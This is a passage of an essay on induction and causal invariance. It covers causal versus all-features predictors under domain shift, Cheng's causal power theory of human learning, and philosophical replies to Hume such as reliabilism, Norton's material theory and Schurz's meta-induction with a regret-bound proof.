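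The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Machlanski and colleagues write that the results suggest that "the assumptions of causal generalization do not hold". On this reading, the theorem is still correct but its conditions failed in these data, as Nastl and Hardt had already suspected. Machlanski and colleagues also used outcomes from the test domain to examine the shifts, and a hospital choosing a predictor for a new site would not have those yet.

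Nastl and Hardt showed that a reasonable way of choosing causal features gave no advantage in 16 real tasks. Causal features might still do better under more severe changes, and the pair's own simulations suggest that they sometimes would. They shifted different parts of an artificial system by varying amounts, and the causal features did better only when the shift was strong and confined to the anti-causal features.

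### Whether the benchmarks test the claim

The usual datasets may not contain changes that could favour a causal predictor. Machlanski and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo on a condition in which a non-causal correlation reverses between training and test data. If the correlation only weakens a little, a predictor that uses it may still outperform a causal one, and that result does not count against the theorem.

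If researchers tested only on datasets with reversals, they would learn how well each method performs under a reversal but not how often reversals occur, and a hospital needs to know both. Nastl and Hardt's tasks are better evidence of how often reversals occur because they come from real differences between populations, although they are not a random sample of the situations in which people use predictors.

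Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, assume that the mechanism producing the label stays the same, but they allow a hidden variable to affect both the input and the label and to have a different distribution in each domain. Their method looks for the worst new distribution compatible with these assumptions and trains the predictor to handle it. They tested it on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured so that colour helps to predict the label in training. When the relation between colour and label was reversed in the test, their method was right 76% of the time, while ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation both scored about 10%.

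Jalaldoust and Bareinboim claim only competitive results on PACS and OfficeHome, two collections of pictures in different styles. They think their assumption is at most approximately true of these pictures. The large win came in a test where researchers had built in the reversal.

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, offer another reason why methods with good theoretical guarantees have not consistently beaten ordinary training. The guarantees usually require many or very varied training domains, but real datasets have few, so nobody can check whether the conditions for success hold. A method designed to remove everything unstable may also discard some of the stable information it needs. By contrast, Vuong and colleagues report that ensemble methods, which combine several models or average their parameters, have beaten ordinary training by a wide margin without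 requiring anyone to identify causes.

### Where causal methods have done better

Some causally motivated methods have nevertheless outperformed others on real data. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) introduces one that is designed to separate causal from anti-causal information. The method's accuracy in its worst domain was higher than that of any other method compared, but its average accuracy was only competitive. The minimax theorem would lead one to expect this, since it doesn't cover average accuracy. Nastl and Hardt also mention promising results by Salaudeen and Koyejo on recognising wild animals in photographs.

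*A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that a network designed using causal assumptions beat ordinary training on almost all the datasets it was tested on from WILDS, a collection of datasets with real changes of environment. Most of the other methods compared only matched ordinary training. The methods' own developers reported both of these successes. The successes are also compatible with Nastl and Hardt's results, because a method can be designed using causal assumptions and still predict from variables other than the causes of the target.

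Causal knowledge does not always favour such a restriction. According to *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024), Piccininni recommended that medical researchers use only the causes of an outcome, whereas Lemmon and colleagues also considered its Markov blanket, which is made up of the outcome's causes, its effects, and the other causes of those effects. Once all of these are known, the other variables in the diagram add no information about the outcome. Two clinicians could therefore agree on the diagram and still choose different predictors, depending on how stable they expect the outcome's effects to be.

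Nastl and Hardt themselves point to two medical cases that may favour causal methods. In the first, Nestor and colleagues trained models to predict deaths in hospital from records made in 2001 and 2002, and tested them on later years. When the hospital's information system changed in 2008, models that used the raw records became much less accurate. But models did surprisingly well if the researchers had first grouped the records into clinical concepts, so that different measurements of the same bodily quantity counted as one variable.

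Nastl and Hardt suggest that this supports causal modelling if the concepts reflect causal relationships. The case does show the value of knowing how the records were produced, since the change was in the software, not the patients' bodies. But many measurements in intensive care are signs of how ill a patient is rather than causes of death, so the case gives little support to predicting from causes alone.

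In the second case, Cooper and colleagues used records of pneumonia patients from 78 American hospitals to identify those with a low risk of death, whom doctors might safely treat at home. Caruana and colleagues later pointed out that a predictor trained on the records could class patients with asthma as low-risk and recommend sending them home. These patients were less likely to die than others because hospitals had a policy of sending them to intensive care, where they received aggressive treatment that they would not get at home.

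The case for causal reasoning is strong here, although nobody compared causal predictors with all-features predictors. Removing features that are effects of the target would not have solved the problem, because asthma was a cause of survival through the treatment it led to. A doctor has to know that asthma led to this treatment and that sending the patient home would prevent it. Haavelmo's economist made the same mistake with interest rates when he relied on a correlation that depended on the policy he was about to change.

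## Invariance in human causal learning

People apply causal knowledge in new settings without any statistical training. Someone who gets a headache from a new medicine at home will expect the same on holiday, even though their stress, sleep and diet may differ. The psychologist Patricia Cheng and her colleagues think people can do this because they assume, usually without noticing, that a cause works the same way in both places. They offer this as an answer to Hume, arguing that if nobody observes causation, and experience is useless unless nature stays the same, people must supply the assumption of invariance themselves to form usable causal beliefs.

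### Dividing an effect between its causes

Ichien and Cheng begin *Revisiting Hume in the 21st century* by defending Hume's claim that people do not observe causal relations, even though people often seem to see them. In a 1946 book, the psychologist Albert Michotte described an experiment in which people watched an object, A, cross a screen and stop when it touched a second object, B, which then moved away. People often said they saw A launch B. In another of his experiments, B was already moving to and fro before A arrived. People no longer saw a launch, although the display was identical from the moment of contact. Ichien and Cheng argue that if the launch had been part of what reached the eye, people would still have seen it when a second possible cause of B's movement was added.

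They also imagine a moving ball hitting a stationary one, as seen from a cloud that travels with the first ball. From there, the first ball seems to be at rest until the second one hits it. In Newton's physics this is the same event, but people on the ground and on the cloud would name different balls as the cause.

Vision may still contribute something of its own. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) cites experiments in which adults' impressions of launching depended on where the image fell on the retina, and others in which infants reacted differently to launches than to similar delayed events. This evidence counts against a strict reading of Hume, but it makes little difference to induction, because someone who saw one ball launch another would still not have seen what the next ball will do.

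Even people who can see a simple collision as causal face a harder task when several causes are present, because they observe only the combined result. Park, McGillivray and colleagues (2022) point out in *Causal invariance as a tacit aspiration* that the Moon's orbit depends on the pull of the Earth, the Sun and every other body, but no telescope will show a separate orbit for each. Similarly, a patient cannot tell just by observing a headache whether the medicine or a bad night's sleep caused it. To divide an effect between a candidate cause and the background causes, a learner has to assume something about how causes combine.

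### Causal power

Cheng published her own proposal in 1997. The generative causal power of a candidate is the probability that it would produce the effect in an individual if all other causes of the effect were absent. If the effect is at least as common with the candidate as without it, the formula is

power = (P(effect with cause) − P(effect without)) / (1 − P(effect without))

Suppose that 60% of the patients who take a medicine in a randomised trial get a headache, compared with 20% of those who do not take it. The power is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 0.5. Of every 100 patients on the medicine, about 20 would have had a headache anyway, so we can't tell whether the medicine affected them. Of the other 80, half (40) got a headache.

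Cheng predicts the headache rate in a new place by taking the background rate there and adding half the proportion of people who would not have headaches without the medicine. If 80% of people there have headaches without the medicine, the prediction is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. Carrying over the raw difference of 0.4 instead would give an impossible rate of 1.2.

Liljeholm and Cheng, in *When Is a Cause the "Same"?* (2007), set out the assumptions behind the formula. The medicine and the background causes must influence headaches independently, each acting as if the others were absent. The background causes must not prevent headaches, and they must be as common among patients who take the medicine as among those who do not, which random assignment makes likely. Using the result elsewhere also requires assuming that the medicine has the same power there. If every patient would have had a headache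 anyway, the formula gives 0/0, as it should, because the medicine could not make a visible difference in anyone.

### What counts as working the same way

Another alternative to Cheng's rule, besides adding the raw difference, comes from logistic regression, which statisticians often use for yes-or-no outcomes. Its simplest form assumes that a cause multiplies the odds of the effect by a fixed number. In the trial above, the medicine raises the odds of a headache from 1:4 to 3:2, so it multiplies them by six. The table gives the headache rate that each rule predicts for people who take the medicine in places with different background rates.

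| Background rate | Same causal power (0.5) | Same raw difference (0.4) | Same multiple of the odds (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.96 |

All three rules fit the original trial, but each treats a different quantity as invariant. Ichien and Cheng argue that only causal power is logically consistent. The numbers above can illustrate their argument against adding. Someone who estimates the medicine's strength as 0.4 will predict a headache rate of 0.4 in a place with no background causes. If that prediction comes true, it should be possible to work back from the second place to the original rate of 0.6. But combining a strength of 0.4 with the original background rate of 0.2 gives 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.08 = 0.52.

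The mismatch arises only because Ichien and Cheng add when predicting from the first place to the second, but use Cheng's rule when predicting back. Adding in both directions gives 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, as observed. The rule about odds is also consistent between any two places where some people, but not all, have headaches. Ichien and Cheng defend the switch by saying that independent influence is the only reasonable default in a new place, but anyone who favours another rule will dispute that premise.

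Their stronger point is that adding the raw difference makes no sense for most medicines, because the difference would stay the same only if the medicine never affected a patient who was going to have a headache anyway. But some causes do exclude one another, as tickets do in a raffle with one winner. If there are 100 tickets, a gift of 40 raises the chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.6 for someone who holds 20, and from 0.5 to 0.9 for someone who holds 50. Cheng's rule, applied to the first person's result, would predict only 0.75 for the second.

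The raffle supports the view of the psychologists Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum. They showed in 2005 that the raw difference and causal power are both maximum-likelihood estimates of a cause's strength (the values that make the observed data most probable), but under different assumptions about how causes combine. They interpreted each assumption as a possible mechanism. Liljeholm and Cheng correctly reply that causes which exclude one another are not independent, but a learner who knows how raffles work should still add the causes' strengths.

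The choice of rule also affects whether a relation seems to have changed. Ichien and Cheng describe one place where 12 of 36 patients have headaches without a medicine and 30 of 36 have them with it, and another where the figures are 6 of 36 and 24 of 36. The medicine raises the proportion of patients with headaches by the same amount in both places and multiplies the odds by ten in both, but its causal power falls from 0.75 in the first to 0.6 in the second. Ichien and Cheng conclude that the medicine's influence is not invariant, and that logistic regression obscures this because it relies on an unobserved quantity that produces a headache when it passes a threshold. They prefer the simpler hypothesis that the causes act directly and independently. A threshold is plausible for headaches, however, since pain comes in degrees. Their argument is stronger for pregnancy, because it is hard to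 imagine a single quantity through which a fertility treatment and a government limit on family size both act.

### Whether people generalise by causal power

Liljeholm and Cheng tested what people transfer from one setting to another. They showed 50 undergraduates the results of two imaginary studies of allergy medicines, one patient at a time. Patients took medicine A in the first study and A and B together in the second. The students saw whether each patient had a headache before treatment, guessed whether the patient would have one afterwards, and then saw the answer. At the end, they said whether B causes headaches. Liljeholm and Cheng never asked about A, because the wording of a direct question might have suggested one rule or another.

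For half of the students, the number of patients with headaches rose from 16 to 22 out of 24 in the first study and from 0 to 18 out of 24 in the second. The causal power is 0.75 in both, so someone who reasons by causal power can attribute everything in the second study to A. Someone who reasons by raw differences will see an increase from 0.25 to 0.75 and attribute the increase to B. The other students saw data in which the raw difference was 0.25 in both studies but the causal power changed. When the causal power was constant, 18 of 25 students said that B was not a cause, compared with 5 of 25 when the raw difference was constant. Cheng's theory predicts this pattern, whereas carrying over raw differences would produce the opposite one.

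In *When is a cause the "same"?*, Barberia, Baetu and colleagues (2014) suspected that the procedure had made the problem too easy. Students could ignore patients who already had a headache and look only at the rest. Assuming no headaches went away, six of the eight remaining patients in the first study developed a headache, as did 18 of the 24 in the second. Both fractions are three quarters, so the students could have reached Cheng's answer by comparing them. When Barberia and colleagues used a procedure that prevented this shortcut, people responded to changes in causal power, but also to changes in the raw difference and in the rate of the effect when the cause was present.

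Cheng could reply that the main idea of her formula is to ignore patients who would have had a headache anyway, and that students who thought of this had understood something about causes. But her formula is supposed to describe how people learn in general, including when they cannot see who would have had the effect anyway. *Two Heads Are Better Than One, but How Much?* (Vadillo, Ortega-Castro and colleagues) also reports that people do not always combine causes as the normative rules require. The evidence suggests that causal power influences how people generalise, but not that they rely on it alone.

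People also need to judge whether a causal link exists, which is a different question from how strong it is. Griffiths and Tenenbaum measure this with causal support, which compares how probable the data are if the link exists with how probable they are if it does not. In the two studies with equal causal power, support is 2.0 for the first and 15.3 for the second, because the second study's rise from 0 headaches to 18 is much harder to attribute to chance than the first's rise from 16 to 22. Holyoak, Lee and Lu (2010) credit Griffiths and Tenenbaum with an explicit account of how a learner can represent this kind of uncertainty. This account is compatible with Cheng's rule for combining causes, and in 2008 Cheng and her colleagues published Bayesian models that use both.

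### When a cause stops working the same way

Causes often interact, and Cheng's theory would be of little use if it required people to deny this. Park and colleagues therefore treat invariance as a default and as a standard for revising beliefs. A learner works out what would happen if the causes acted the same way together as they do alone. If something else happens, the learner has a reason to look for a better description of the cause.

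In their example, someone believes that fibre protects against metabolic syndrome because eating whole fruit lowers their blood sugar. They then find that fruit juice with the same amount of pulp doesn't lower it and may raise it. Fibre has not had the same effect in both foods, so the belief needs revision. A better hypothesis is that intact cell walls protect people by keeping the sugar away from the lining of the gut. This accounts for both fruit and juice. It also predicts that apple sauce should be worse than an apple, but that crushing an avocado should make little difference because it contains little fructose.

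*Nodes from Arrows* (2026) similarly proposes that people redefine a cause when they meet an interaction, so that they can keep treating the cause as invariant. People may instead keep their description of the cause and suppose that something else interferes with it. Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo (2018) cite evidence that when a cause's strength varies between contexts, people infer that unseen background factors interact with it.

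In *Causal Invariance Guides Inference of Empirical Integration Rules*, Bye and Cheng (2022) tested whether people treat interacting parts as a single cause. The 254 participants studied the side effects of imaginary mineral supplements. In one group, no supplement caused stomach aches on its own, but certain pairs did. These participants then learned that a mixture of O, P, J and K caused stomach aches, although O and P together did not, and were asked whether J and K would cause them without O and P. Participants who simply extended the rule that harmless things become harmful in combination could answer no, while those who treated a pair as one cause that acts independently of everything else should answer yes.

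Of the 18 participants who met all the preregistered criteria for having learned the rule about pairs, 14 answered yes and four no. After learning that J and K together caused stomach aches but J alone did not, only one of the 18 thought that K alone would. So they applied one rule to the supplements within a pair and another to the pair as a whole, as Bye and Cheng had predicted.

Those 18 people were the only ones in the group of 128 who met every criterion. Bye and Cheng found a similar pattern in a larger subset who met only the most basic criterion. The result also has more than one explanation. For example, O and J might have been the harmful pair, since nobody had tested them together. By choosing J and K, the participants showed that they preferred not to assume an interaction between the old and new supplements, but the data did not require this.

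### Whether the need for invariance is a reason to believe in it

Hume wrote that if the course of nature might change, all experience would become useless. Cheng and her colleagues quote this remark in support of their assumption, but Hume was explaining why experience cannot establish that nature will stay the same. Their conclusion is about what a learner needs, and a learner's need for nature to stay the same is not evidence that it will.

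Park and colleagues distinguish knowing how causes would combine if they were invariant from knowing that they are invariant. A learner can know by reason alone that two lamps which each give 1,000 lumens will together give 2,000 if neither affects the other. If the lamps together give only 1,500, that conditional is still true, and the learner has found out that one lamp affects the other.

In *Humans' Invariance Assumption*, an online commentary, Cheng suggests that people evolved to reason this way because it was crucial to survival. If so, the assumption served our ancestors well, but this appeal to past success faces the same objection as Goodman's preference for entrenched words. Woodward replies to Cheng that a way of reasoning is justified if it helps people achieve their goals, such as having causal knowledge that applies to new situations, and that people's use of it doesn't make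 it correct. This is a better standard, but showing that a method meets it requires evidence that the method will work in the situations where people will use it.

Wu's main claim is that Bayesian updating, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, does not explain where a learner's idea of causation comes from, how the learner organises similar cases for general use, or what makes an expectation a belief. Hume traced the idea of necessity to the feeling of passing from one event to another that usually accompanies it. Cheng replaces this with an innate framework for interpreting evidence. According to Wu, this is a different account of where causal ideas come from, not just a mathematical version of Hume's.

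Wu also insists that explaining how someone came to be confident does not show that the confidence is rational. For Cheng's theory, this means that even perfect evidence that everyone is born assuming invariance would not answer Hume's question about justification. A more elaborate Bayesian theory would not answer it either. In 2009, Griffiths and Tenenbaum gave the example of Edmond Halley, who noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed similar paths, concluded that they were one comet and predicted that it would return in 1758. Three sightings were enough because he could rely on Newton's physics. On their account, people can also learn background theories like this from experience, but Wu notes that the explanation ultimately relies on basic assumptions about causality.

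Invariance is more useful as a standard for revising beliefs, because a failure of invariance is a sign that the learner may need a new hypothesis. As Wu explains, updating moves probability between hypotheses that the learner already has, so someone whose only hypotheses are that fibre helps and that it doesn't can update on any amount of evidence without ever thinking of cell walls. Park and colleagues say that their theory covers when to revise a belief, not how, so the learner still has to think of the alternative.

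The signal also comes only after a prediction has failed. Wu gives the example of a medicine whose ingredient and capsule colour have always varied together. As long as they do, a learner who attributes recovery to the colour and one who attributes it to the ingredient will make the same successful predictions, and each will think they have found an invariant cause. If the manufacturer then changes only the colour and patients still recover, the first learner has to revise their belief. They now have good reason to expect the ingredient to work in a capsule of a third colour, provided that it keeps acting on the body as it has so far.

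## Justifications of induction that do not try to refute the sceptic

Anyone who expects a medicine's ingredient to keep working as it has so far relies on an inductive premise, and an inductive sceptic will ask for a reason to accept it. Some philosophers think they don't owe the sceptic a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can agree with Hume that no chain of reasoning leads from "past loaves of bread nourished us" to "the next loaf will", yet deny that this makes the inference unjustified. Whether the lack of such reasoning makes the inference unjustified depends on what justification requires.

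### Natural kinds and reliable habits

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows this. In an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, Jones believes he has just seen a mountain goat. If his eyesight is reliable in those conditions, his belief is justified, even if he knows nothing about optics.

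Kornblith (1993), in *Inductive inference and its natural ground*, argues that inductive knowledge is possible because human psychology fits the causal structure of the world. On his view, nature contains kinds, which are stable clusters of properties held together by causes, and people have an innate tendency to look for them. Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, also connects kinds with reliable induction. He describes kinds as "homeostatic property clusters", in which some mechanism tends to keep the properties together. These clusters can have exceptions, unlike the essences in Ellis's theory.

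Diseases may be kinds of this sort. According to de Canson, in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, the process underlying a disease is a mechanism that makes its symptoms, response to treatment and likely course tend to occur together. A doctor who recognises part of the cluster can usually predict the rest correctly.

Psychologists since the 1970s have found that people reason badly about samples. In 1971 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people confidently judge whole populations from very few cases. Kornblith quotes a colleague who asked two of these psychologists, "If we're so dumb, how come we made it to the moon?" He answers that a few cases are often enough if the population is a natural kind. Suppose a geologist melts one sample of each of 100 minerals and concludes that all samples of a mineral melt at the same temperature as the one she tested. If 97 of the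 minerals have a uniform melting point, 97 of her conclusions are true. She would do much worse if she estimated the wealth of 100 towns from one inhabitant of each.

A geologist who generalises from samples of a mineral need not know why minerals are uniform. Their causal structure makes her habit of generalising reliable, even though it isn't one of her premises, and reliabilists hold that this reliability is enough to justify her inferences.

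One objection is that this shows only that we are justified *if* the world contains stable kinds. To show that it contains them, we would have to argue from the kinds we have observed so far. Sankey, who is sympathetic to Kornblith's approach, accepts that an appeal to the uniformity of nature seems circular for this reason.

Reliabilists can accept that their defence of induction is conditional on its reliability and deny that this is a defect. They distinguish being justified from being able to show that one is. If Jones had to establish that his eyesight was reliable before he could justifiably believe the goat was there, he would need a justified belief about his eyesight, then another about whatever supported that belief, and so on, and nobody would be justified in believing anything. Job de Grefte, whom Norton quotes in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* (2024), claims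 only that induction may be reliable, and so justified, even if nobody can give an argument for it.

James van Cleve went further in 1984. Most of his past inductions from true premises had led to true conclusions, so he inferred that most inductions from true premises do. If induction is reliable, then a reliable process produced this belief, and he is justified in holding it.

But other methods can pass the same test. Wesley Salmon imagined a psychic who looks into his crystal ball to find out whether crystal gazing will work, and sees that it will. A reliabilist can reply that van Cleve is justified and the psychic isn't, because only induction is reliable. That may well be true, but the psychic can claim the same for crystal gazing. So reliabilism explains how people could be justified, but it doesn't give them an independent way to check that they are.

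Norton objects that van Cleve's premise is probably false, since people make poor spontaneous inductions, such as crediting a chance recovery to the last treatment they tried. He adds that a process that has been reliable may not remain so. This is a good reply to anyone who takes a track record as proof, but de Grefte can accept it, because he claims only that we are justified if induction is in fact reliable.

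Reliabilists face the harder question of which process to assess. Generalising from one sample may be reliable for melting points but unreliable for crystal shapes. If the geologist does both, whether her beliefs are justified seems to depend on how finely we describe the process she used.

### A local fact in place of a rule

Norton thinks this variation shows that there are no universal rules of induction. On his material theory, each good induction is licensed by a fact about its own subject matter. His main example, in *The Material Theory of Induction Stated and Illustrated* (Norton, 2021), is about crystals.

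Marie Curie processed tons of residue from uranium ore, and carried out several thousand crystallisations, to obtain a few tenths of a gram of radium. She must have seen very few crystals of nearly pure radium chloride. Yet in a couple of sentences in her 1903 dissertation, she wrote that they looked exactly like those of barium chloride. Ernest Rutherford repeated this ten years later as a fact about radium salts in general, and neither of them thought the generalisation needed a defence.

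The rule "some As are B, so all As are B" can't explain their confidence, because it permits bad inferences as well as good ones. Common salt normally forms cubes, but it can form octahedra if urea is present. A chemist who saw one cube would be wrong to infer that every salt crystal is a cube, but right to infer that every salt crystal belongs to the cubic system, whose crystals have three equal axes at right angles.

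Norton argues that restricting the rule to natural kinds doesn't help. Being a perfect cube seems as natural a property as any. Some philosophers define natural kinds as the ones that support induction, but then the restricted rule amounts only to the claim that induction works for the kinds that support it.

Chemists relied instead on what they knew about crystals. In the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, René Just Haüy proposed that the crystals of each substance are built from tiny blocks of one shape. If each substance had a single characteristic form, as his theory implied, a chemist could deduce the form of every sample from one. Later chemists found exceptions. Carbon, for instance, forms both graphite and diamond. What survived was a weaker fact:

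Generally, each crystalline substance has a single characteristic crystallographic form.

This fact justifies an inference from one sample to all, with the specific risk that the substance may have more than one form. Curie reduced that risk by comparing radium chloride with barium chloride instead of describing radium chloride's form directly. Radium and barium are so alike chemically that if barium chloride had a second form, she could expect radium chloride to have it too. The resemblance also has a structural basis, since radium atoms can replace the barium atoms in the crystal with little change to the arrangement.

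So causal structure often supplies the fact that licenses an induction, and scientists who are worried about the induction can use that structure to decide what to investigate. But the fact need not be causal. Someone who draws a sample at random can generalise from it without knowing what caused anything in it. Norton therefore thinks Hume was too restrictive in treating all inferences beyond observation as inferences about cause and effect.

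Norton also holds that an induction is good if the fact that licenses it is true, but that a person can know it is good only by being assured of that fact. This distinction matters for an objection by Ruth Weintraub. Suppose someone melts a few samples of bismuth at 271°C and concludes that all bismuth melts at that temperature. The licensing fact is that bismuth is an element, and elements are generally uniform in such properties. Weintraub points out that if this person believed bismuth was not an element, their conclusion would be unjustified, whatever the facts. Norton agrees, but attributes the failure to the person's beliefs, not to the logic of the inference.

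That answer sounds like reliabilism, since a fact can support an inference even if nobody knows it. De Grefte argues that the material theory is committed to reliabilism about justified belief. Norton rejects this, saying that his theory concerns how propositions support one another and that someone who knows the relevant facts can cite them as reasons.

### Where the licensing facts come from

Chemists learned by induction that most substances have one crystal form. That induction needed its own licensing fact, which someone also had to learn. In 2010 Thomas Kelly pressed this objection by asking about the moment just before people first gained inductive knowledge. At that point they knew only particular observations and what follows from them by deduction. To go further they needed to already know some general fact, and they knew none. Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn later added that each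 licensing fact would have to be more general than the last, so the series could never end satisfactorily.

Norton replies to Kelly that scientists can provisionally assume the general fact they need as a hypothesis, use it to draw conclusions, and look for independent support for it later. Norton (2025), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, compares the assumption to a debt, which the later support repays. If scientists cannot find that support, they must give up the hypothesis and whatever depended on it.

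Aristotle assumed that matter inherits its properties from the elements it contains, and derived earth, air, fire and water from combinations of hot or cold with moist or dry. People used this assumption for some two thousand years but never found the independent evidence it needed. Chemists eventually replaced it with the hypothesis that elements persist unchanged through chemical processes. They found evidence for this hypothesis and used it to work out the modern table of elements.

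Norton also denies that the licensing facts must become more and more general. In the winter of 1862–63 the physicist Hermann Helmholtz gave a lecture on the evidence for the conservation of energy, which came from pendulums, springs, steam engines, burning fuel and electric batteries. Each had its own history of experiments. When Einstein later identified mass with energy, chemists' evidence for the conservation of mass also became evidence for the conservation of energy, and vice versa. Anyone who traces the support for the law will go through much of physics and chemistry, and will return to some of the same facts.

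Norton argues that these circles are harmless, because a circle does damage only if it produces a contradiction or leaves open what to accept. He compares mutually supporting results to the two sides of an arch. Circular support for universal rules of induction does leave open which rule to accept, since the psychic's rule supports itself as well as the scientist's does.

This seems a good answer to Kelly, because it explains how a science can begin without any general knowledge and how later work can strengthen its early guesses. But Norton's own arch appears to fail the same test. If we give every law in it an end date, as Beebee did with necessary connections, the altered laws support one another just as the originals did. Norton expects further evidence to settle such contests, but no evidence from before the end date can settle this one. Physicists would reply that nothing they know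 suggests such a change. That is an excellent reason not to expect one, but only for people who accept what physicists know, and the sceptic does not.

Norton believes that the problem of induction cannot be stated without universal rules, but Hume's dilemma applies equally to a single inference about a single loaf of bread. The material theory is more successful as an account of conditional justification. Under this theory, we must name the fact on which an induction depends, and someone can then test that fact using other facts.

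### Following whichever method has done best

Schurz wants to give the sceptic a reason to use induction without assuming any fact about unobserved cases. He starts from an argument by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who held that if any method can succeed in predicting the unobserved, induction can, so people have nothing to lose by using it. Norton thinks this is the best of the rival answers to Hume, but complains that it leaves us like a drowning man clutching at straws.

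It also isn't obvious why induction should do as well as a successful psychic. In *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), Schurz answers by applying induction to methods of prediction rather than directly to events, an approach he calls meta-induction. If the psychic keeps being right, the meta-inducer will increasingly predict what the psychic predicts.

In *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, Spelda and Stritecky describe a version of the rule that matches a well-studied machine learning algorithm. Suppose there are *m* methods, each predicting a number between 0 and 1, such as the chance of rain. A method's loss is the distance between its prediction and the outcome. All the methods start with a weight of 1.

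1. In each round, the meta-inducer predicts the average of the methods' predictions, counting each in proportion to its weight.
2. When the outcome is known, she multiplies each method's weight by e^(−η × its loss).

The number η sets how quickly she lowers the weight of methods that do badly. Her guarantee concerns A, her total loss after *n* rounds, and B, the total loss of the method that did best. The proof tracks the sum of the weights, which starts at *m*.

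1. The final sum is at least e^(−ηB), because that is the weight of the best method alone.
2. In a round in which her own loss is *a*, the sum shrinks to at most e^(−η*a* + η²/8) times its previous size. This follows from a standard inequality, together with the fact that the loss of an average prediction is never greater than the average of the losses.
3. After *n* rounds, the sum is therefore at most *m* × e^(−ηA + *n*η²/8).
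4. Putting the two limits together and taking logarithms gives A − B ≤ (ln *m*)/η + *n*η/8.
5. The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln *m*/*n*). Dividing by *n* then shows that her average loss exceeds that of the best method by at most √((ln *m*)/(2*n*)).

With ten methods, this limit is about 0.034 for 1,000 rounds and about 0.0034 for 100,000. To choose the best η, she has to know the number of rounds in advance. Otherwise, she can reduce η as she goes along. Spelda and Stritecky give a limit of 1.78√((ln *m*)/*n*) for that case, which is about 0.085 with ten methods after 1,000 rounds.

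The proof doesn't depend on causes, laws or the uniformity of nature. The outcomes could come from a stable mechanism, from one that changes every week, or from an enemy who sees the prediction before choosing the outcome. Hume denied that anyone could demonstrate that the course of nature will continue. The theorem doesn't imply that it will, so proving it doesn't conflict with his argument.

Schurz then adds that scientific induction has so far predicted better than crystal gazing and its other rivals, so a meta-inducer should now give it most of the weight. Of the three approaches, this comes closest to a non-circular justification, but it justifies something much weaker than the belief that the next loaf will nourish. Spelda and Stritecky distinguish optimality from reliability. In the long run, meta-induction is nearly as good as the best available method, but that method may be terrible.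 If all ten methods have an average loss of 0.5, the theorem guarantees only that the meta-inducer's average loss will be no more than 0.534.

Causal knowledge can help by providing a better method to follow. Suppose a hospital uses both the causal predictor and the all-features predictor from the earlier example, with severity rescaled to between 0 and 1. Here are invented losses for 1,000 patients, where the symptom's relation to the disease reverses after the first 500.

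| | Causal predictor | All-features predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, patients 1–500 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average loss, patients 501–1,000 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Total loss | 200 | 400 |

The meta-inducer's total loss will be at most about 219, although she never has to decide which relation is causal. But when the reversal comes, the all-features predictor has about 98% of the weight, and it keeps its lead for another 100 patients. The theorem allows this because it limits her total loss, not her loss on any particular patient. Someone who knew about the reversal and switched predictors at once would have lost only 150 in total.

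### The no-free-lunch theorems

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out any advantage for meta-induction. They imply that if every possible world is equally probable, all prediction methods have the same expected success on unobserved cases. For example, if all eight possible sequences of sunny and rainy days over three days are equally probable, then after two sunny days the third is as likely to be rainy as sunny, so predicting sun is no better than predicting rain.

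Schurz answers that the equal probabilities are not neutral, because they amount to treating the world as a series of fair coin tosses. Before any observation, they imply more than 99.8% confidence that between 45% and 55% of 1,000 days will be rainy. Someone who starts with these probabilities learns nothing from the past because they have already assumed that it is uninformative. The sceptic is no more entitled to that assumption than the scientist is to assume that nature is uniform.

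He also argues that the theorems are compatible with the guarantee for meta-induction. Wolpert's result concerns a method's average success over all sequences, whereas the guarantee compares the meta-inducer with the best available method within each sequence. In most sequences, no method does much better than chance. If ten methods guess independently at 1,000 coin tosses, the luckiest will typically be right about 52.4% of the time, so a meta-inducer who gets half of them right is still within the guaranteed margin of 0.034. In the rare sequences that have a pattern, one of the methods may do far better than chance, and she will do nearly as well. The theorem doesn't settle whether the actual world is one of these, but she has a reason to use the rule either way.

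### When nobody learns the outcome

All of this depends on feedback, because the meta-inducer can change the weights only when she learns what happened, and in a new environment she may not. Suppose that in the hospital example nobody measures the true severity of the disease after patient 500. The all-features predictor then keeps its 98% of the weight, and she goes on making bad predictions for as long as the hospital uses her. The theorem still holds, but only for the patients whose outcomes she learned.

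Feedback can also mislead if people act on predictions. Intensive care lowered the death rate of pneumonia patients with asthma, so a method that classed them as low-risk would have kept an excellent record until doctors relied on it to send such patients home and some died.

Spelda and Stritecky discuss cases in which feedback is impossible. Astronomers combine signals from widely separated radio telescopes to reconstruct images of distant objects. The data are sparse and noisy, so many images fit them. A program chooses among these images using patterns learned from simulations or ordinary pictures, and nobody can visit the object to check the result. Scientists who use machine learning to reconstruct past climates from tree rings and ice cores have the same difficulty. Spelda and Stritecky also consider adversaries, who may change the environment to make a successful model fail.

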